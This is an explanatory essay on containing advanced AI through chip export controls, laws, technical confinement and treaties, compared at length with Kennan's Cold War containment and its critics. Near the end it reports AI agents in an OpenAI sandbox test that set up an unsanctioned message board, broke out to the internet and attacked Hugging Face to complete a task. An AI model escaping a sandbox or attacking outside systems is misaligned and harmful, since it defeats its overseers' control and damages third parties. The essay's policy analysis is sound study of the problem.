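# Containing Advanced AI by Economic, Legal, Technical and Institutional Means

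## What does it mean to contain an AI without force?

Containing an AI means limiting the reach, spread or growth in power of an AI system, or of a programme that builds such systems, without destroying it. A government could try to stop a dangerous AI project by bombing its data centre, but it could also withhold the chips the project needs, pass a law, require technical barriers around the software or negotiate a treaty. In practice, governments and companies have been using these nonmilitary means.

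The word "containment" has several meanings. American officials in the Cold War used it for a policy of holding the Soviet Union within its borders. Computer scientists use it, more or less interchangeably with "confinement", for keeping a program inside a restricted environment. Since 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now chief executive of Microsoft AI, has used it for a broad social effort to keep technology under control. So two people who disagree about whether AI "can be contained" may be talking about different things.

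### Weights, compute and frontier developers

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model turns inputs, such as a question or an image, into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open weights" afterwards.

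Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, usually counted in elementary arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, counts it this way. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The act places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

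A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about three thousand years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously, would need about four months. People who want to contain AI are interested in compute because, while the finished weights are just a file, training on this scale takes warehouses of equipment that somebody has to manufacture and sell.

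More loosely, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will not identify those companies forever. The legislators seem to have expected this, since from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### Three things people mean by the word

In the narrowest sense, containing an AI means restricting one system in one computer. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, an engineer's diagram of how separate failures combine into a disaster, to study the case of an AI far more intelligent than people. It distinguishes confinement from containment. Confinement is any restriction built into the AI system itself, including its hardware, that limits its effect on the rest of the world. Examples include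 a metal box that shields the machine's radio emissions, code that stops the system from moving physical objects, and a design that only lets the AI answer questions. Containment includes both confinement and measures outside the system, such as using one AI to hold another in check.

The boundary is slightly arbitrary, since Barrett and Baum count the metal box as confinement even though they admit that somebody has to buy and install it. Their choice of goal matters more, because both definitions require only that the AI never gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow world domination. An AI that broke into a few companies' computers and got no further would count as contained. Most people who worry about present systems want more than that, which is a reason to prefer the looser definition in terms of reach, spread and growth.

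Barrett and Baum also leave out measures taken by the rest of society. They class these measures as containment but explain in a footnote that they do not model them. Their tree does include review boards, which could refuse a risky project or steer money away from it, but it leaves out export controls, statutes and most of what a treaty might do.

Limiting the spread of a technology is different from confining a single system, because a company might confine its own system perfectly while a competitor trains an equivalent one. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) defines containment as the power to control a technology, limit it and, "if need be", shut it down, whether it is still in the laboratory or already in use. In some circumstances that includes preventing it from spreading at all. Suleyman worries that inventors lose control of what they have made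 once other people start to copy and adapt it. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph for preserving speech and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music.

Containment can also mean a long-term policy towards a rival, a sense associated with the American diplomat George Kennan. The target is a government with its own territory and industry, which can see what its opponent is doing and respond. Applied to AI, this would mean one state working for years or decades to limit how far another state's AI programme can advance.

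### Why a measure can work on one target and miss another

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment, typically without access to the open internet. It constrains only the copy of the model running inside it, not the developer's next model or a competitor's current one. A Californian statute constrains the company, through its managers and finances, and changes the model's behaviour only if the company then changes the model. Neither constrains a laboratory accountable to a foreign government.

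Export controls on advanced chips can affect such a laboratory. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Suleyman said he expected that cutting China off from the next generation of American chips would considerably slow its programme. On open weights, Wiblin argued that developers who release them give up control over what people do with them, since users can remove the trained-in safeguards. Suleyman objected that removing them takes considerable expertise, and Wiblin withdrew his description of the task as "trivial". But on the larger problem, Suleyman accepted a critic's comparison with trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands.

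He was more optimistic in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview from the same month. He argued that humans could still control AI because it runs on physical chips and cables, and even a fully open model would be on an internet that is "quite a well-policed environment". The two remarks are hard to reconcile. Police and hosting companies can remove a file from the main websites, but not from the drives of everyone who has already downloaded it, and a ban on selling new chips does not affect the chips those people already own.

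### Four families of levers

It helps to sort nonmilitary measures by how they act on the target, whichever official happens to sign them.

Economic levers work by denying developers an input. Under the American chip controls, for example, a Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips has to train with fewer or worse ones, whether or not it accepts the reasons for the controls. Denial works best at a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few parties that they can refuse everyone else. It works slowly, because it limits what a programme can build next but does not affect what it has already built.

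A legal lever penalizes conduct or withdraws permission for it. SB 53 uses penalties. According to AGORA, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, with civil penalties for violations. It does not require developers to have a licence. Suleyman would go further, and told Axios that aircraft are "unbelievably safe" because regulators run an extremely strict licensing regime. Both kinds of lever leave the dangerous capability in place and change the consequences for the people in charge of it, so they depend on somebody noticing a breach.

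Technical levers block an action or detect it. For example, a company might let an AI agent read its customer records but give it no way to send data outside the company, and have a second program alert a human if the agent tries. These controls don't depend on the agent's goals or its respect for the law, but the company has to install them, pay for them and leave them on when they get in the way of work.

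Institutional levers rely on commitments between the parties. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier and proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access to a company's systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would adopt the evaluator proposal, as Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reported. No court enforces such a promise. Its strength depends on what each company expects the other to do, and therefore on verification, meaning some way for one party to check that another is keeping to a limit. Evaluators with good access provide some of that verification.

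The families overlap. An export control is a legal measure, but it restrains a Chinese developer by denying it chips, even if the developer has no reason to fear an American court. An outside evaluator does technical work under an institutional agreement. Asking how a measure acts is still useful, because the answer usually shows how it would fail. An economic measure can fail because another supplier appears, a legal one because nobody notices the violation, a technical one because the software has a flaw, and an institutional one because the other side breaks its word.

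Containment "without force" means containment without armed attack, sabotage or the threat of either. This excludes firing a missile at a data centre, corrupting a rival's training run with malware, even if nobody gets hurt, and deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It includes a court order to switch off a model, although police could ultimately enforce it. The definition sorts measures by method, not severity, and the measures it allows can still be harsh. Suleyman described the American chip controls to Wiblin as "a declaration of economic war", and a complete chip embargo could set a programme back further than a small act of sabotage would. But every nonmilitary measure leaves its target in existence and able to react, which causes most of the hard problems of containment.

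### Suleyman's programme

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is the fullest attempt to put all these measures into one plan. In their 2024 review, *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs trace the book's argument through three chapter titles: "Containment Is Not Possible", "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". They estimate that about three quarters of the book is devoted to supporting the "not possible" claim.

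Suleyman's ten steps start with technical measures and widen to political and social ones. He wants an Apollo-scale effort on technical safety, audits to confirm that the safety measures work, and the use of choke points to slow development and gain time. Critics of the technology should help build it, and companies should find structures that tie profit to a public purpose. Governments should regulate technology and also build it themselves, so that they understand what they are regulating. He wants them to agree on his generation's "equivalent of the nuclear treaty". Engineers should develop a culture of admitting failures, and popular movements should put pressure on everyone else. The tenth step, coherence, requires the other nine to reinforce one another.

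Suleyman's programme includes all four families. Technical safety is a technical lever, choke points are economic, regulation is legal, and treaties bind states to each other. Audits fall between the technical and the institutional. Culture and popular movements are meant to supply the will to use these levers rather than act as levers themselves. In a passage from the book reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, Suleyman concedes that limiting proliferation "means real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders".

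In *Containment for AI*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman (2024) argues that AI calls for a generational response like the one the West mobilised early in the Cold War, and that the effort will rest, as Kennan's did, on laws and treaties. He later retracts much of this comparison. He does not mean containment "in the geopolitical sense" and is not looking for a new Soviet Union to compete with; the balance of power he wants is "between humans and their tools". Nor does he mean a sealed box, although he would put rogue AI malware in one. He keeps the scale of Kennan's ambition and the idea that policy has to work on every level at once, but little of the mechanism.

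This disclaimer may not hold. One of the ten steps is to use choke points, and the best-known example is the American export controls on chips, which are aimed at China. A programme that includes export controls looks competitive to those who cannot buy the chips, even if that is not the intent.

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They argue that landing on the moon was a daunting engineering problem, whereas an international programme for AI safety would be a "wicked" one, closer to ending poverty. They doubt that any conceivable nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They are less critical of the steps on government and alliances, which they think European and American legislators had begun to act on. Their doubt about a global authority seems well placed, but it applies less to a measure such as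 a reporting law, which one state can adopt by itself. In 2023, while running the AI start-up Inflection, Suleyman also argued for limits on open weights that would have protected companies like his. He admitted to Wiblin that this was "a total conflict of interest".

Suleyman's own use of the word has since narrowed. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" and pairs it with "align", which means making a system care enough about people not to harm them. He adds that a system that keeps improving itself would have to be contained and aligned in perpetuity. By September 2026, he was using "containment" to mean reducing a system's autonomy, deciding which tools it may use and keeping it inside its intended environment, according to remarks reported in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*. That is close to what Barrett and Baum call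 confinement.

The wider programme continues in Microsoft's new code of conduct for AI, which, according to TecnoAndroid, provides for independent checks and for thresholds tied to training compute. But Suleyman's latest worry is about the AI system itself. In an essay covered by CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, he accuses Anthropic of training its model Claude to think that it may be conscious and have rights, which he believes will make it harder to contain. He calls this a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by experiment.

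## What did Kennan's containment doctrine say, and what did its critics object to?

The Cold War sense of "containment" comes from two texts by George Kennan. In February 1946, when Kennan was running the American embassy in Moscow, the State Department asked him to explain why the Soviet government had become so hard to deal with. He answered with a secret cable of more than 5,000 words, soon known as the Long Telegram. In July 1947 the journal *Foreign Affairs* published his article on the same subject, signed "X". Officials had read the cable, but the public knew only the article, and some of the fiercest criticism of Kennan concerns points he made in one and left out of the other.

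### A government that needed enemies

The first part of the "Long Telegram" (Kennan, 1946) summarizes the world view presented in Soviet propaganda, which held that capitalist states surrounded the Soviet Union, that permanent peace with them was impossible, and that their quarrels with one another would inevitably lead to wars. Kennan argued that the recent war had disproved most of this. Apart from the Axis powers, the capitalist countries had shown no interest in a crusade against the Soviet Union and had ended up fighting on its side. Because the Soviet leaders kept repeating a theory that events had refuted, Kennan inferred that they needed it for domestic reasons.

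Kennan thought the underlying reason was insecurity. Russians had once feared the nomads who shared their open plain. Later their rulers feared the richer and better organised societies of the West, because their own system was fragile and might not survive the comparison. Marxism gave these rulers a respectable excuse for dictatorship, the only way they knew how to govern, and Kennan called it their "fig leaf". If he was right, Western concessions could not make the Soviet leaders feel safe, because Western conduct had not caused their fear.

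In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), the "X" article, Kennan gave ideology a larger role and explained how Soviet hostility sustained itself. The Bolsheviks first justified their police state by pointing to capitalists at home. Once they claimed to have eliminated those capitalists, they could not admit that ordinary Russians might oppose them, so they had to blame enemies abroad. By 1947 millions of people worked in institutions justified by this foreign threat, which gave them a strong reason to insist it was real. Kennan also remarked that anyone who treats the world as an enemy for long enough will eventually be right.

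### Pressure, retreat and decay

Kennan thought the Soviet leaders were hostile but cautious, because Marxist theory made them patient. In his account, they expected capitalism to collapse anyway, so they saw no need to hurry and thought it foolish to risk the one established socialist state for a quick gain abroad. He compared their policy to a stream that flows wherever it can and tries to fill "every nook and cranny" of world power. He expected them to accept any barrier they could not pass and keep up the pressure elsewhere.

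Kennan thought Soviet leaders would give way more readily at any one point than Napoleon or Hitler, but that a single defeat would not discourage them, so Western policy had to be as steady as their own. In the last part of the telegram, which the National Security Archive reproduces, he wrote that an adversary who has enough force and makes clear that he will use it "rarely has to do so". In the article he also warned that threats and bluster could leave the Kremlin unable to retreat, even if it wanted to, because its prestige would be at stake. Western governments should therefore make demands that it could meet without humiliation.

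Kennan then asked what would happen inside Russia if the West held out for ten to fifteen years. He expected trouble because the population was exhausted and disillusioned, and because the economy, though it could produce steel and machinery, had no proper highway network and maintained its equipment badly. The Soviet state had also been through only one transfer of supreme power, from Lenin to Stalin, which Kennan said took 12 years to consolidate and caused millions of deaths. The Communist Party had doubled its membership since its last congress, while the same few men stayed at the top. If rivals for the succession appealed to this inexperienced membership for support, the Party might split, and no other organisation could hold the country together. Russia might then change "overnight" from one of the strongest societies to one of the weakest.

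Kennan predicted that Soviet power would either break up or gradually mellow. He admitted that nobody could prove this decay had started, but he thought it was a strong possibility.

Kennan first says that the Soviet leaders have no timetable, and later that no messianic movement can face frustration indefinitely. These claims are in tension, because if the leaders can wait forever, it's unclear why fifteen years of waiting should frustrate them. The article's best answer is that the leaders could wait but their system could not, since exhaustion and the succession problem would get worse with time. On this reading, the regime's problems at home do most of the damage, and containment denies it the foreign successes that might have compensated for them.

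### What Kennan meant by counter-force

The most quoted sentence in the article calls for "the adroit and vigilant application of counter-force" at constantly shifting points. Kennan never explained what counter-force was, and many readers assumed he meant armies. He admitted in his memoirs that the term had caused confusion.

The telegram is clearer about the means he preferred. It ends with five recommendations, none of them military. Americans should study the Soviet movement calmly, and their government should educate the public about it. They should solve the problems of their own society, because he described communism as a parasite that fed on "diseased tissue". They should offer other nations, especially the tired and frightened ones in Europe, a more attractive picture of the future. Finally, they should keep their own methods, since the greatest danger was that they would become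 like their opponents.

Kennan soon had a chance to act on this as director of the State Department's new planning staff from 1947 to 1949. According to *A Kennan for Our Times* (Kimmage and Rojansky), he helped to conceptualise the Marshall Plan while he was there. The plan spent about $13 billion on European recovery between 1948 and 1952. It followed from his view that communist parties might win power in France and Italy because people there were poor and demoralised. He thought the Red Army was unlikely to invade. He also limited the territory that mattered to five regions that could produce modern military power on a large scale: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland with its neighbouring industrial areas, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the last was in hostile hands, and the main task was to keep the other four out of them.

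Kennan still wanted armed strength in reserve. In a lecture at the National War College, one of several from 1946 and 1947 later collected as *Measures Short of War* (Kennan), he told his audience how much "a little quiet armed force in the background" contributed to the pleasantness of diplomacy. At the time, this force included the world's only atomic bombs. Rojansky and Kimmage, in *George F. Kennan, Containment, and the West's Current Russia Problem*, describe his version of containment as "primarily non-military", which seems fair as long as "primarily" is understood to leave room for armed force.

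Kennan's containment was also harsher than the five recommendations suggest. In 1948 he pressed for a permanent organisation to conduct covert political warfare, and the directive that created one permitted sabotage, among other activities. That March, worried that the communists might win the Italian election, he suggested that the Italian government ban their party before the vote, although he expected a civil war to follow.

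### Lippmann's objections

Walter Lippmann, then probably the most influential newspaper columnist in America, answered the "X" article in a series of columns in the autumn of 1947, which he collected in a short book, *Cold War* (Lippmann, 1947). He agreed with Kennan that only contrary force, not argument, would move the Soviet leaders, but he objected that the policy would waste American power.

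Lippmann argued that if the United States committed itself to responding wherever the Soviet Union pushed, Moscow would choose the time and place of every contest. Washington would have to work through weak and unreliable client governments around the Soviet border and would neglect its natural allies in Western Europe, who would resent being treated as clients and fear a war on their own soil. He also saw a constitutional problem, because a president who had to apply counter-force at a moment's notice would need Congress to approve unlimited money and troops in advance. Time's *Lippmann's Cold War* reported that he could not see how the American system would allow this.

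He also thought the plan left no room for error, bad luck or bad management, which a prudent strategist would allow for. In a passage reproduced by the City University of New York, he complained that Kennan asked readers to assume both that Soviet power was already decaying and that America would soon live up to its highest hopes.

Lippmann's most interesting objection was to Kennan's explanation of Soviet conduct. Kennan had attributed it to ideology and the needs of the dictatorship, but neither explained why the Soviet Union had expanded in 1945 in particular, or why it had stopped where it did. Lippmann's explanation was that the Red Army had defeated Germany and was standing in the middle of Europe, and Stalin was using it as the tsars would have done. So Lippmann wanted American diplomacy to concentrate on a settlement under which the Soviet, British and American armies would all leave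 the Continent. Once the Red Army had gone home, it could return only by an open invasion, which American air power would deter. If Moscow refused such a settlement, its refusal would at least make its intentions clear.

Critics charged that containment neglected diplomacy. Responsible Statecraft (2023) quotes Lippmann's attack on the idea that diplomats should consider a settlement with unfriendly powers impossible. The "X" article is open to this criticism because it says a good deal about waiting for the Soviet system to change and almost nothing about what the two governments might negotiate in the meantime.

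Kennan's official position kept him from replying in public, and he did not publish his own account until his 1967 memoirs. By then he accepted much of the criticism but thought Lippmann had attacked the wrong man. Lippmann treated the article as the reasoning behind the Truman Doctrine of March 1947, in which the president promised support to free peoples everywhere. Kennan had finished the article in January and had objected to the doctrine's sweeping language. Lippmann also accused him of forgetting Russia's traditional insecurity and nationalism. Kennan could have pointed to the telegram, which is full of both, but it was still secret. He had also moved towards Lippmann's position on Germany. In 1948 his planning staff drafted "Program A", a proposal for most of the occupying forces to withdraw to a few small enclaves, but the American government never adopted it.

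Lippmann's alternative had its own problems. The Spectator's *Mr. Lippmann Attacks* (1947) called the existing policy "half-baked and lukewarm" and Lippmann's "red hot". American troops would have to cross an ocean to return to Europe, while Soviet troops would be a few days' march away. His prediction about the allies was also largely wrong, because the West European governments wanted an American commitment and obtained one through NATO in 1949. He was right about the clients, as the United States later learned in South Vietnam.

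### NSC-68 and the military version

In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the communists won the Chinese civil war. Paul Nitze, who succeeded Kennan as director of the planning staff, led the team that drafted NSC-68, a secret review of national strategy completed in April 1950. According to *Kennan and Containment, 1947* (2012), Nitze saw the Soviet threat as primarily military, while Kennan saw it as political. The drafters extended containment from the main industrial centres to the whole world, arguing that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere".

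NSC 68 called for a huge expansion of the armed forces but gave no total cost. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, expected it to be about $40 billion a year, but Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, advised him to leave the figure out. The White House had requested about $13.5 billion for defence in the fiscal year 1951. NSC 68 put military spending at about 6 percent of national output and said that in an emergency the country could devote half its output to defence, foreign aid and investment for war, as it had in the Second World War. Truman hesitated until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Congress then provided roughly $48 billion for the fiscal year, more than three times the original request. Spending fell after the Korean armistice but never returned to its earlier level.

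Nitze made a serious argument that Kennan's political measures had worked under the protection of the American atomic monopoly. That monopoly had ended, and Western conventional forces were weak. The drafters feared that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. Many in Washington concluded from the Korean War that Moscow would now use armies where political methods failed.

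Kennan supported the defence of South Korea but rejected the larger conclusion. He did not think the Soviet leaders intended to attack the West, and he saw little sense in setting a year of maximum danger because he believed they had no timetable. He complained that the planners inferred intentions from capabilities. The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* recounts his worry in 1950 that "the militarization of thinking" would make any careful estimate of Soviet intentions unwelcome. In a long paper that January, he had already argued against relying on nuclear weapons or using them first. In *Containment Then and Now* (Kennan, 1985), he argued that the weapons race itself was what most needed to be contained.

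The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the standard account of this disagreement in *Strategies of Containment* (1982). Under symmetrical containment, a state answers each challenge where it occurs and with the same kind of means, so it meets a local invasion with local troops. Under asymmetrical containment, the state chooses where and how to respond, and applies its strengths against the adversary's weaknesses. It might answer military pressure in one region with economic aid in another, or decide that some losses don't matter.

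The choice between symmetrical and asymmetrical containment depends largely on whether one thinks resources are limited. Kennan did, so he tried to separate vital interests from peripheral ones. NSC-68 assumed that the American economy could expand to meet almost any need, so it treated fewer interests as expendable. Symmetry avoids abrupt escalation, but it is expensive and leaves the initiative with the adversary, as Lippmann complained. Asymmetry is cheaper, but it requires a government to tolerate visible defeats or threaten something drastic. Asymmetrical containment can also be military. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear retaliation in the 1950s, an asymmetrical policy that Kennan disliked intensely.

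Kennan's plans as an official were asymmetrical, but his "X" article called for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached on a peaceful world. Readers could reasonably find the policy of NSC-68 in that phrase. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he came to regret not stating the geographical limits of his proposal.

### Too passive, or far too ambitious

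Critics on the right thought that containment conceded too much. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist turned CIA consultant, published *Containment or Liberation?* in the early 1950s. The Kirk Center's *Kennan, Lippmann, Burnham, and the Great Strategy Debate* explains that he offered a detailed alternative, which he called "liberation". Burnham argued that a purely defensive policy could not win, because a Soviet Union left to consolidate what it had already taken would eventually be strong enough to take the rest. The 1952 Republican platform also objected on moral grounds, calling containment "negative, futile and immoral" for abandoning the peoples of Eastern Europe.

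Kennan answered that the policy already aimed at change in the Soviet system, but by letting its weaknesses develop. He argued that an open campaign to free Eastern Europe would put Soviet prestige at stake, which he had warned against, and might start a war. In 1953 Eisenhower set three teams to argue for rival strategies and put Kennan in charge of the one defending containment. The president adopted parts of all three, but not rollback by force. When Hungarians rose against Soviet control in 1956, the United States did not intervene. This suggests that most advocates of liberation were unwilling to accept its risks once they held office, although it doesn't answer their moral complaint.

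Later critics made the opposite objection, that the Vietnam War was the natural result of a doctrine with no geographical limit. Successive American governments treated a communist victory in Vietnam as a defeat for containment, partly because they feared that allies elsewhere would doubt American promises. By 1968 more than half a million American troops were in the country, and about 58,000 Americans died in the war. Officials defended the intervention in terms of containment, and Lippmann, who opposed the war, could claim to have predicted it.

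Kennan was among the critics. Testifying before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1966, he said that Vietnam was not a region of major industrial or military importance and that he would see no reason for the United States to become involved if it were not already. He thought the country would win more respect by giving up an unsound position than by stubbornly holding it. His testimony was consistent with his list of five industrial regions, but it does not entirely clear him of responsibility, because he had written the sentence about "every point" and did not publicly correct the usual reading of it for twenty years.

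### CoCom, the economic instrument

The longest-running economic measure of containment was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept three lists of goods they agreed to withhold from communist states: munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses, such as advanced machine tools and computers. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members changed the lists and granted exceptions by unanimous agreement, but each government issued its own licences and prosecuted its own offenders.

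The members disagreed from the start about what the controls were for. American officials at first wanted to slow the growth of the whole Soviet economy. West European governments needed the trade and preferred to withhold only goods with a clear military use. The lists were long during the Korean War, and in 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. After the armistice the Europeans insisted on looser controls, and in 1954 the members shortened the lists considerably. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that applied to China. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States itself asked for more exceptions than any other member.

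Soviet agencies also obtained controlled goods illegally. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents describing a large organisation that collected Western technology through theft, front companies and legal purchases.

The best-known leak involved two reputable firms. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg provided the controllers. To get export licences, the exporters described the equipment as simpler than it was. An employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped with the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985. The Japanese authorities inquired briefly, found nothing wrong and acted only in 1987, after the Americans produced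 more evidence. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

American officials probably exaggerated when they blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Some quieter Soviet submarines had entered service before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, had helped the Soviet navy learn how easily the Americans could hear its boats. The case is more useful as evidence about enforcement, because two governments with little reason to look closely had licensed the exports, and CoCom learned the truth from an informant.

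Historians have mostly given the controls modest credit. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the early embargo did little to slow Soviet growth. Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), distinguished the attempt at economic warfare, which the allies soon refused to support, from the narrower embargo on military technology, which lasted four decades. He found that the embargo worked best when Washington led consistently and followed its own rules. In 1987 a panel of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls also cost the United States about $9 billion a year and eliminated nearly 190,000 American jobs.

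By the 1980s the Soviet Union was years behind in computing and microelectronics. CoCom must have contributed to this by making equipment scarcer and more expensive, but it's hard to say how much. Soviet planners had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, which tied them to ageing designs, and Soviet factories were slow to adopt even the technology they had. CoCom dissolved in March 1994, a little more than two years after the Soviet Union did.

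### Did containment cause the Soviet collapse?

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, 44 years after the "X" article. Kennan's predicted date was three decades too early, but some details of his forecast look remarkably accurate. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, weakened the Party's apparatus to reform the country. Boris Yeltsin then bypassed the Party and appealed directly to Russian voters, and there was indeed no other institution that could hold the union together.

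It is harder to show that containment caused this. Those who credit it argue that the West denied the Soviet Union easy gains, forced it into an arms race it could not afford, and showed its citizens a more prosperous way of life. In *Why Containment Can Stop the China Threat*, published in The National Interest, Hal Brands argues against Lippmann that the Cold War did expose America to great evils, as Lippmann had warned, but that America had to accept them to avoid greater ones. In a 2000 article, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth also stressed outside pressure, arguing that the Soviet Union fell behind partly because it was cut off from the international networks in which Western companies were developing new technology. Some admirers of Ronald Reagan go further and credit his military build-up and covert programmes in the 1980s, which drew more on Burnham's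 ideas than on Kennan's.

The evidence that Reagan's military build-up was decisive in the Soviet collapse is weak. The CIA estimated that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since the mid-1970s and did not jump in response. Military spending was a very heavy burden, but it had been for decades. *Armageddon Averted* (Kotkin, 2001) attributes the collapse mostly to internal causes, including an obsolete industrial economy, falling oil revenue after the mid-1980s, and a generation of leaders who sincerely believed they could humanise socialism. None of these required the United States to resist Soviet expansion at every point. That expansion may even have hastened the collapse, since in the 1970s Moscow took on expensive clients in Africa and a war in Afghanistan, and stricter containment would have spared it these costs.

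Kennan's political version of containment has a better claim to credit for ending the Cold War than the military one. The East Germans who fled through Hungary in 1989 were heading for the prosperity of Western Europe, which the Marshall Plan had supported. But that prosperity explains only why people rejected the system, not why Gorbachev, unlike earlier leaders, declined to shoot them. In an October 1992 article for the *New York Times*, Kennan himself dismissed the idea that any American party or administration had won the Cold War. He argued that the militarised hard line had strengthened the hardliners in Moscow and delayed the change he had predicted.

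## Which assumptions of Cold War containment carry over to AI?

Kennan's policy rested on several assumptions about the Soviet Union. It had one identifiable government, whose motives a careful observer could work out. It had a border, so other governments could see whether it was expanding. It would retreat when it met firm resistance, and its system would decay while its opponents waited. The policy also assumed that the Soviet and Western economies were largely separate, and a similar separation from AI becomes doubtful once businesses depend on it.

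How well these assumptions fit AI depends on the target, which may be a rival state's AI programme or the AI systems themselves.

### The adversary, its border and its caution

A rival state fits the first assumption fairly well. American officials know which government they are dealing with when they restrict chip sales to China, and they can study its speeches, budgets and history, as Kennan studied the Soviet government in Moscow.

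AI systems are harder to understand than Soviet leaders were. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, on a task its designers thought was impossible. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, found a weakness that gave them access to the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed. In hindsight, it is easy to see that they were trying to finish the task, but OpenAI had set that task itself and still failed to keep them in the sandbox. Kennan also benefited from the fact that Soviet leaders changed slowly, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and what an evaluator learns about one model may not hold for the next.

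Some of the danger comes from people who can't be identified in advance. War on the Rocks points out that much of the harm from a released model would happen later, when individuals use it maliciously. Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described AI risks as uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life, while they considered the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons comparatively well understood.

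Physical equipment is the closest thing AI has to a border. A large data centre has an address and uses a great deal of electricity, but a file of model weights can be sent to any country over an ordinary network connection. This also makes it harder to tell when containment has failed. An invasion is obvious, but the owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft for months, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

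Kennan expected the Soviet leaders to retreat because they believed history was on their side. Many people in the AI race believe almost the opposite. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" and argues that Beijing sees no way to ease off while it is slightly behind. A government that expects the race to settle everything has little reason to accept a barrier and wait.

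Kluth compares two games from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks Cold War deterrence became stable in this way. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. He thinks Chicken describes the AI rivalry better because the technology is changing too fast for stable habits to form. This view may be too gloomy, since drivers in Chicken do sometimes swerve, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. The comparison also assumes that one decisive victory will settle the contest. If AI instead brings many gradual advantages, the rivals will have more rounds in which to learn restraint.

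The agents in the OpenAI test behaved a little like the stream to which Kennan compared Soviet policy. But they had no prestige to protect or war to fear, so nothing in Kennan's account suggests that firmness alone would make them stop. Unlike the Soviet Union's opponents, however, a company can switch its agents off.

### Whom does time favour?

The assumption that time favors the side doing the containing carries over worst. Kennan expected Soviet power to decay, but the best AI systems have become more capable every year. A barrier that holds this year's models may not hold next year's, so a government's position will worsen if it only waits.

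People also disagreed during the Cold War about whether the opponent would grow stronger or weaker over time. NSC-68 called for rapid rearmament on the grounds that the Soviet threat was growing. Patience makes sense for someone who believes the opponent is weakening, even if it means losing a few contests, but the belief that the opponent is growing stronger is a reason to act early and drastically. Bargaining theorists have modeled this problem formally. A policy that rules out force therefore needs to account for whether the opponent is growing stronger or weaker.

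An individual model's weights stay fixed after training unless somebody trains it further, although users can give it better tools. Defenders can study the model and repair the flaws it exploits, perhaps with the help of newer models. Time therefore favours the defenders against any particular model, even one whose weights are public, but its successors remain a problem.

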